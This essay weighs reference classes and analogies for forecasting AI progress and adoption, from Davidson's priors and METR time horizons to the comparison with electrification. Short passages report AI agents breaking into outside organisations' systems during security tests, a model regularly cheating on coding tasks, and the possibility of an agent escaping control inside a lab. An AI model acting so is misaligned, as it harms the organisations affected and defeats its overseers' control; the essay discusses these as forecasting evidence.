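*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows how much the choice of reference class can change a forecast. It estimates the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036, defining AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into the research and that no one had developed AGI.

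If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, because after 64 failures by the end of 2020, the probability that the next 16 years would all fail too was 65/81. But before any trials, the rule puts the chance of success on the first one at one half. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, the founders of the field would therefore have had to expect a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years.

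Davidson therefore replaced the one half with a lower starting figure, the first-trial probability. In the simplest version of his model, if this is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is

1/(N + n),

and the chance of success at some point in the next 16 years is 16/(N + n + 15). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 20 per cent again.

To choose N, Davidson looked at four reference classes. The table shows what each implies for 2036 with 64 failed years.

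| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson found the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to develop | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% | Weakly |
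| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least |

The figures for ambitious technologies come from a list of 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, Davidson's conservative estimate assumes only a 25 per cent chance of success within 100 years, which makes N about 300. He also gave a lower bound of 1/3000 for this class, which would make the chance by 2036 0.5 per cent. The forecast can therefore vary more than twentyfold within a single class, depending on how one interprets its history.

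The figure for conjectures comes from AI Impacts, which found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson considered these the best data of the four, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The class he thought most relevant had worse data and vaguer limits. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead cheaply into gold, which would presumably have given a lower figure.

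He also had to choose what to count as a trial. Counting growth in research effort instead of years raised his central estimate from 4 to 8 per cent, and counting growth in computing power raised it to 15 per cent. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

The calculation has the form of an induction, but AI's own record contributes little to the result. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence that it was far off. Most of the answer therefore comes from the first-trial probability, which comes from comparing AGI with other things. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader dismissed the idea of a "first trial" as useless. Someone replied that this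 assumption makes little difference, because the result depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes behind it. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but the forecast still depends on analogies that Davidson himself called fairly weak.

He meant the figure as a starting point to revise in light of other evidence. A forecaster in 2026 knows much that his isolated observer did not, including what AI systems can already do.

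### The dispute about the outside view

Davidson described his method as an outside view. The economist Robin Hanson is one of the best-known defenders of relying on past patterns in arguments about AI. There is a good case for doing so, because people who reason from the details of a plan can be badly wrong, as Kahneman's team was about its school course, and a past pattern does not depend on how vividly the forecaster can imagine the future. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recalls a forecast that Hanson made in 2012. Hanson asked AI experts how much of the way to human-level ability their field had come in the past 20 years, assumed that progress would continue at the same speed, and concluded that the rest would take a century or more. An expert who said ten per cent, for example, implied another 180 years.

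Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks such arguments often turn into "reference class tennis". Each side cites its favourite class to end the discussion, although AI differs from the members of that class more than they differ from one another. He suspected Holden Karnofsky, then a prominent critic of his views, of doing this when Karnofsky compared future AI with Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. Yudkowsky also gives an ancient example from Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates argues that opposites come from each other, as waking comes from sleep, so the living must come from the dead and souls must exist between lives.

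One reader objected that Yudkowsky was using a reference class too, since he had put AI in the class of things that people should think about in detail and without precedents. Yudkowsky answered that this was like calling baldness a hair colour. He was right that refusing to use a reference class doesn't amount to using one. But arguments from detail also have a track record, which includes I. J. Good's failed forecast that engineers would get from lizard-level to Newton-level machine intelligence by 1978.

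Yudkowsky has also proposed a test for distinguishing the two kinds of argument. If the new case is less like the members of the class than they are like one another, he says, the argument is only an analogy. The test catches many bad arguments, but it measures overall similarity, which can mislead. Mercury, unlike copper, iron and silver, is liquid at room temperature, but it conducts electricity as they do. Russell's chicken, on the other hand, had no reason to think that its last morning was unlike the others. AI could differ from every earlier technology in many ways and still spread slowly, if what slowed the others also slows AI.

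In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, proposed giving up the term "outside view". Someone had told him that people have to rely on the outside view to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in what AI systems can do) because nobody has seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because past cases help most when there are many of them.

"Outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had noticed people using it for extending a trend, averaging several estimates, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He had heard the same model of AI progress called both an "outside view" and an "inside view". He objected that calling these other methods "outside view" gave them the good reputation of reference-class forecasting. He asked people to name the method they were using, and to say "analogy" when there are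 few cases or the similarities are weak.

Yudkowsky replied that people would start calling everything reference class forecasting. Kokotajlo thought that would still be an improvement, because people would be prompted to ask which class was being used and why. Another reader had rarely found the term "outside view" confusing, and suggested saying "an outside view" to show that there are several. This reader also worried that people who gave up a bad outside view might replace it with a worse argument from detail.

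A third reader pointed out that induction and analogy differ only in degree, since even someone who uses the last ten years to predict how late this year's Christmas presents will be has to judge that this year is like the others. Hume and Keynes said much the same about all induction. But the degree matters a great deal, because it takes much more argument to show that AGI belongs with mathematical conjectures than to show that this Christmas belongs with the last ten.

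### Whether any evidence could count against "AI is different"

Rejecting every precedent also creates a problem. *But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, discusses three arguments that people overstate the risk from AI. The first is that people can control AI because rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years. The second is that there is no reason to expect AI to pursue one goal single-mindedly, since humans and chimpanzees do not. The third is that, in AgentMa's view, AI systems had not begun to improve themselves, because progress depended on building more computing hardware. AgentMa says the reply to each argument is that a superintelligence would be different, because it would be more alien or able to find a way round any obstacle.

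AgentMa calls this reply "self-sealing" because people describe the future system so loosely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way the argument needs, and nothing about present systems can refute the argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related criticism of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, although it reports that they list six kinds of observation as support, such as a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks.

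The charge is fair when nobody says what the difference is. But Turing said how he thought computers were different, so later engineers could test whether machines with more storage did more. Claims about AI can be as specific. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if an AI system completes a software project of several weeks by itself, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Someone who says AI is different because it will speed up its own development can agree in advance to become less confident if neither happens by a certain date.

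AgentMa also argues that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. A reply signed by an AI agent called Luci, below the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, correctly points out that this counts equally against the confident claim that AI is relevantly the same. If nobody knows why coerced populations did or did not stay under control, we can't tell whether the same causes would apply to AI.

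Another reader, Vivek S, thought the history of other technologies was a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor reason to deny that AI will automate all intellectual work. Electricity and television did not automate it, but there was never a clear way they could have, and with AI there is. Using the same precedents for one conclusion but not the other is reasonable because the two outcomes have different causes.

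Even people who reject arguments from history usually still use them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, say that using the past to dismiss the risks of AI "stands on shaky ground". But they also argue from past cases when they warn against calling any future AI impossible, because many of today's systems would have seemed impossible a generation ago. Their argument has some force, since Turing's critics said that no machine would use words properly, but people may remember the failed claims of impossibility better than the ones that have held up.

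### Extrapolating from earlier AI systems

One way to avoid the reference class problem is to predict the progress of AI from the record of earlier AI systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people need to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled almost six times in those 29 months.

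Extrapolating the trend in AI models' horizons is much closer to the induction about metals than to an argument from the steam engine. There are many measurements of one quantity, any of which could have departed from the trend, and a forecaster can check a prediction of the next model's horizon within months.

The forecaster still has to choose which past cases to use. METR found that horizons doubled every 89 days when it fitted the trend to models since 2024, but about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Horizons grow about seventeenfold in a year on the faster trend and less than fourfold on the slower one. Choosing a starting year is a small reference class problem, although new measurements can settle it fairly soon.

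People can also correct this kind of evidence. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported a fix that lowered the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20 per cent cut sets the trend back by only about a month. The claim that AI resembles a new species can't be corrected in this way, because it isn't based on measurements.

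But the measurements have an upper limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This result therefore does not show whether the trend has continued, sped up or begun to slow. Until METR has longer tasks, anyone who extends the trend line is relying only on the earlier measurements.

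Extending the line to a different kind of work or system requires a larger assumption. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with results that can be scored. Someone who concludes that an AI system with a one-month horizon could run a company for a month is assuming that running a company resembles a long software task in whatever determines success. Adding more models to the graph does not test this linking premise.

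Erdil's article for Epoch AI gives examples of how such extensions have failed. He compares extrapolating from what AI systems can do with reasoning from first principles about how hard a task is. In a 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write down rules for every contingency. That was a sensible generalisation from the software of the time, but systems that learn from data then did many tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Economists next described AI as a machine for making predictions, because that was what it did best in the 2010s, but this description became outdated when systems began to write and draw. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics.

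Erdil finds the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 per cent in ten years. The calculation starts with the 20 per cent of tasks that language models could affect and assumes that 23 per cent of those are worth automating, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. If costs on these tasks fall by about 15 per cent, the whole economy gains roughly 0.8 per cent, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for better versions of the language models of 2024, but not as a forecast for AI in ten years, because he expects AI to do many tasks by then that it could not do at all in 2024.

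He concludes that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI systems can already do to some extent, and that reasoning from first principles is better for tasks they cannot yet do. His examples support the first claim better than the second. They include failed extrapolations but no successful first-principles forecasts, and the most famous forecast he mentions, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, is still unresolved.

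Erdil's own first-principles forecast starts from the human brain. A machine with as much computing power and experience as the brain uses for a task should be able to do that task too, if it has a good enough learning algorithm. He assumes that finding the algorithm will take at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit based on how much useful computation evolution could have done. People have so far used perhaps 10³⁰, and he expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If each tenfold increase between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ is equally likely to be the one that yields the algorithm, the chance of finding it by 2030 is 3/15, or 20 per cent. He halves this to 10 per cent in case the model is wrong, though he thinks other considerations should raise it again.

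This method compares AI with brains instead of comparing future AI with present AI. Its result also depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10³⁶ operations, the same reasoning would give a chance of 3/6, or 50 per cent, before any discount. Nobody knows how long such a search usually takes, because the only one known to have succeeded is evolution.

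## How well do comparisons of AI with earlier technologies hold up?

Economic historians can trace how earlier technologies spread, whereas nobody can rerun evolution to see how long a search for intelligence usually takes. Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electricity to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their argument is worth examining closely because historians know the history of electricity well and part of the conclusion can already be tested. The argument links the two cases by assuming that whatever delayed the gains from electricity will also delay the gains from AI.

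### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they object to treating it like a separate species. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

The forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on dividing the path from the laboratory to society into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into products that people can use. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of adoption, which may require changes to firms, social norms and laws. The slides of Narayanan's talk of the same title give an example from programming. The language model is the method and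 a code editor built on it is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and society may later adapt by having software made to fit each user. A better model speeds up invention, but it does not shorten the time a hospital needs to retrain its nurses.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly, so they don't count a disappointing new model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. They also denied that "normal" means predictable. Few people foresaw that chatbots would become companions, for example, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. They described their core claim, that AI affects society when people deploy it and not when a laboratory develops it, as so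 weak that many readers find it almost a tautology. Almost any outcome would fit that claim, but their forecast that AI's effects will take decades is specific enough to be proved wrong.

The name "AI as Normal Technology" has caused some of the confusion. A reviewer in Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, expected it to lead to "constructive misinterpretation". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI systems will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do, as Narayanan seems to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title in an ideal world.

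People often contrast the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published two weeks earlier. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and each generation builds a better one until they far surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor say the two views are hard to combine because they make different assumptions about what causes social change. When the *AI 2027* group asked them what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. They mention that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong.

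### Why factories waited for the gains from electricity

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883 (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). A factory then usually had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned steel shafts running the length of the ceiling on each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room.

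At first, manufacturers replaced only the steam engine. In 1895, one electric motor in the basement of a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the mill's existing shafts. Some manufacturers later adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. This removed the need for overhead shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-story building with machines arranged in the order the work passed through them.

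Factories took about forty years to change to electric power. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, and that they took about two more decades to reach half. Devine puts the share in 1929 at 78 per cent. Productivity followed a similar course. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that for about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1 percentage point a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was over 5 percentage points a year.

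David and Wright give several causes for the delay. Until about 1914 to 1917, electricity from large power stations was too expensive or unavailable for many factories. Owners also had little reason to scrap a steam-powered plant that still earned money. David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), also says that engineers and architects had to work out the details of the new design for many kinds of factory in many places, and that it took time for enough of them to gain experience.

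The surge of the 1920s also had causes unrelated to electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour better just when new investment let them rebuild.

Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. David and Wright think Britain moved faster because it could copy technology that Americans had already developed. But British manufacturing productivity grew by only about 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937. So even if AI does follow the pattern of electricity, its effects could depend on whether it follows the American or the British pattern, which differed in how long the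 change took and how much it achieved.

### Which causes of delay apply to AI

Bartha's requirements ask whether the connection in the source could hold in the target, so each cause needs its own check.

| What delayed electric motors | Does it also delay AI? |
|---|---|
| Cheap power was not available everywhere | Mostly no, since anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot |
| Old plants still earned money | Partly, since AI runs on computers that firms already own, but many firms have old software and records that it cannot easily use |
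| Factories needed a new layout | Yes, since firms have to reorganise work to get the full benefit |
| Few people knew how to design the new factories | Partly, since few people have reorganised a firm around AI, but AI systems can supply some of the expertise |

The first row counts against the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people in the 1990s first had to wait for computers to become affordable, and learned to use the internet gradually as it got faster and cheaper. Companies now release a new AI feature to hundreds of millions of people on one day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but say it feels much faster than it is because people have to decide about each new feature as soon as they hear of it.

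The best evidence offered for a long delay in adopting AI concerns organisation and law. American air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems this causes are obvious. Doctors who rely on a chatbot's diagnosis remain liable for malpractice. Factories faced fewer such rules when they adopted electric motors, so the delay in hospitals or aviation could be longer than the comparison suggests.

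Testing can also take time. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises Narayanan's argument that developers have to put some systems, such as self-driving cars, into real use to discover the failures the systems learn from. People may be reluctant to be test subjects during that time. The delay matters far less for a program that drafts emails, because a bad draft does little harm.

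David had already applied the electricity analogy to computers. In 1990 many economists wondered why computers had done so little for productivity, and he suggested that firms were still reorganising, as factories had been in 1900. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, and Pethokoukis writes that David "looked prescient". But growth slowed again about ten years later, and one success is little evidence that such analogies predict reliably.

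David warned in the abstract of *Computer and Dynamo* that the analogy has many limits if taken too literally. He and Wright later found that computer equipment had spread at almost exactly the rate at which motors spread between 1899 and 1914, and they suspected this was a coincidence. They thought the history could legitimately show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to come or how fast computers would spread. Likewise, the history of electricity gives us a good reason not to dismiss AI just because profits have yet to rise, but a much weaker reason to expect the gains in the 2040s.

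### Evidence from users, firms and output

By some counts AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. According to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), personal computers took nearly two decades to spread, while AI reached hundreds of millions of users within a few years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

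These numbers include anyone who asks a single question. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. They also criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends have joined, and stops before the growth slowed. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI began to select the model automatically.

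The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. It has changed the wording of the question, which affects the answers, so only figures from the same wording can show a trend. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months with the wording unchanged, a rate of six percentage points a year. Electric motors went from under 5 per cent of factory power in 1899 to just over 50 per cent in 1919, or a little over two points a year.

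However, the Census figure can include a firm with a hundred employees if only a few of them use a chatbot, whereas the historical figure measures how much of the work electric motors did. A survey in 1900 that asked whether a factory had any electric motor would have found far more than 5 per cent that did. Nobody has measured AI's share of all work in a way that we could compare with Devine's figures for horsepower.

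McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. These figures come from managers' own reports, and a firm that passes its savings on to customers might see no extra profit even if its output has grown.

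Programmers took up AI early, and researchers can count what they produce. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find users who want it. Similarly, the motor in the basement at Taftville replaced the steam engine but left the rest of the mill as it was.

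An experiment, now dated, gave an even less favourable result. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (July 2025), 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them faster. In February 2026 METR said that programmers were by then probably faster with AI, but it could no longer measure the effect well, partly because many programmers did not want to do tasks without AI.

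People have taken up AI faster than factories took up electric motors, but output has lagged behind use, as it did with motors. This fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast and some forecasts of rapid change. Sarma and colleagues report that people who expect rapid diffusion point out that electricity also seemed to achieve little for decades. They think AI systems that can overcome obstacles to their own deployment will break the pattern later. Because both sides expected modest gains in 2026, finding them should not change anyone's view much. A jump in output as large as the one factories saw in the 1920s, but within a few years, would count heavily against the comparison.

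### Agents that pursue goals and help build their successors

Critics of the comparison say that AI differs from electricity in important ways because it can act towards a goal and help build better AI. Whether either difference is critical depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and a report by Anadolu Agency (July 2026) describe cases in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests. Nothing in the history of electrification resembles this, because an electric motor cannot look for ways around a barrier, so we cannot use that history to predict how well people will control such agents. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that we can. They argue separately that people can keep AI under control without first making its goals match ours, and that this does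 not seem particularly hard. The break-ins are evidence that it was harder than some developers had supposed, but not that it is impossible.

Goal-directed behaviour matters less for the pace of adoption. It could slow adoption, since a bank may hesitate to install an agent that might exceed its instructions. But an agent that can finish a job unsupervised saves more labour than a chatbot that only answers questions, so firms have more reason to reorganise around it.

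AI's ability to help build its successors challenges the linking premise more directly. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by Davidson in which automating even part of intellectual work speeds up further adoption. Motors were adopted slowly partly because few architects had experience designing factories for them, and the motors could not help with that design. An AI system can rewrite old software or plan how a firm should use the next system, but it cannot as easily repeal a law on medical liability or persuade two departments to merge.

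The developers' own figures suggest that AI already does a good deal of AI research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has built an automated research "intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days. But Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

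There is less independent evidence, and it is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that writing the code is easier for AI than judging whether the research is good.

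A simple calculation indicates how much difference such figures could make. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest as slowly as before. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*).

Research goes 1.35 times as fast when *s* is 0.26, 5 times as fast at 0.8, and 20 times as fast at 0.95. The speed rises slowly at first, then steeply as the share of work left to people nears zero. Someone who expects the last tasks to be hard to automate will therefore side with Narayanan and Kapoor, while someone who expects them to be automated soon after the others will side with *AI 2027*.

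Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. They also think that AI researchers are nowhere near building a system that improves itself. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement. They deserve credit for naming a difference that would weaken the comparison.

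Narayanan and Kapoor have made other predictions that people can check sooner. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not quite contradict the prediction, since people may be glad to give to charity, but it makes it harder to believe that trained people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

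### Two other comparisons

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, when people moved from doing work by hand to supervising the machines that did it. By analogy, they expect that more and more of what people do at work will be "to work with and control AI" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

The weakest premise in this argument is that supervision will continue to need people. A power loom could not detect faults in its cloth, so its owner had to pay someone to watch it. One AI system can already check another's work, if not always well. Horses also kept working long after the steam engine arrived, because they carried goods to and from the railway. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in about 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries could by then do nearly all the work that people had kept them for. The comparison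 with human workers is reassuring only if there is work that people can do and AI cannot, or that customers prefer people to do.

People compare AI with nuclear weapons to argue that governments could contain it. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most capable AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The argument is that international control slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, so it could do the same for AI. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

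The comparison with nuclear weapons assumes that AI depends on something as scarce and countable as plutonium, which is doubtful. Advanced computer chips come closest, since few companies can make them and a large data centre is hard to hide. But anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it as easily as any other large file, which no one can do with plutonium. The comparison therefore supports a treaty on training the largest models more strongly than one on who may use them afterwards.

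### How people choose the analogies

People have compared AI with many things besides electricity, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a tool, a weapon and a pollutant. He grouped them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what effects it has. Maas warned that lawmakers who adopt an analogy without reflection may regulate the wrong thing. For example, if a delivery robot injures someone, a court that thinks of the robot as a tool will look first at its user, while a court that thinks of it as an animal may hold its keeper responsible even if the keeper was careful.

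Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, accepted that analogies can help to explain an idea, but objected that people who warn that AI is dangerous often use them as arguments. He thought this gave the false impression of a specific, credible model of future AI. He also accused these people of being selective, because they readily criticise analogies that do not suit their conclusion, such as comparisons of AI with human beings. A comparison with alien invaders, for instance, leaves out that companies train AI on human writing and try to test it before release. Somebody who wanted to reassure us could compare AI with dogs, which people bred to be useful and friendly.

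A defender of such analogies can answer that one case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The effect of human beings on other apes is a good reply to the claim that a more capable species could not displace a less capable one without hating it, and it gives the danger initial plausibility. The defender can also point out that "AI is just a tool" is a comparison too, so dropping every frightening analogy would still leave reassuring ones.

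Even after both replies, Barnett's complaint remains a sound warning against using one comparison to settle how likely the danger is, and it applies to optimists too. Narayanan and Kapoor chose electricity, which took forty years, but someone else might have chosen the smartphone. David and Wright noticed that economists had listed so many inventions as general-purpose technologies, from the waterwheel to the laser, that history might not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. With so many candidates, people can easily find one that spread at the speed they expect. Choosing electricity is defensible because David and others worked out why it took so long, and a critic can check those reasons one at a time.

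### What waiting can test

The pace of adoption becomes easier to judge each year, as the Census Bureau repeats its question and economists measure output. The comparison with electricity will look better than it does now if half of American firms use AI in 2031 but their output per worker has hardly changed, and worse if AI has by then reorganised whole industries. People will be able to correct their forecasts, and most mistakes will be easy to recover from. For example, a firm that wrongly expected slow adoption can usually buy the software a year late.

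We could wait to see whether AI will cause a catastrophe, or whether people will keep control of it permanently, but if the pessimists are right, waiting could destroy the chance to act on the answer. Years without trouble are also weaker evidence than they seem, like the hundred days on which Russell's chicken was fed before it was killed. Each year in which people keep control of AI is a success, but the next year's systems will be more capable, so the rule of succession does not apply.

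Evidence about adoption cannot fill this gap. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* treats the two questions separately, and says a reader can consistently accept its arguments about the economy and reject those about safety. *AI is not normal technology* takes nearly that position. Slow adoption would still help by limiting how many power stations and banks depended on AI before anyone discovered a fault. But the companies that build the most capable systems use them before anyone else does, so an agent could escape control inside one of those companies before most other firms had adopted it.
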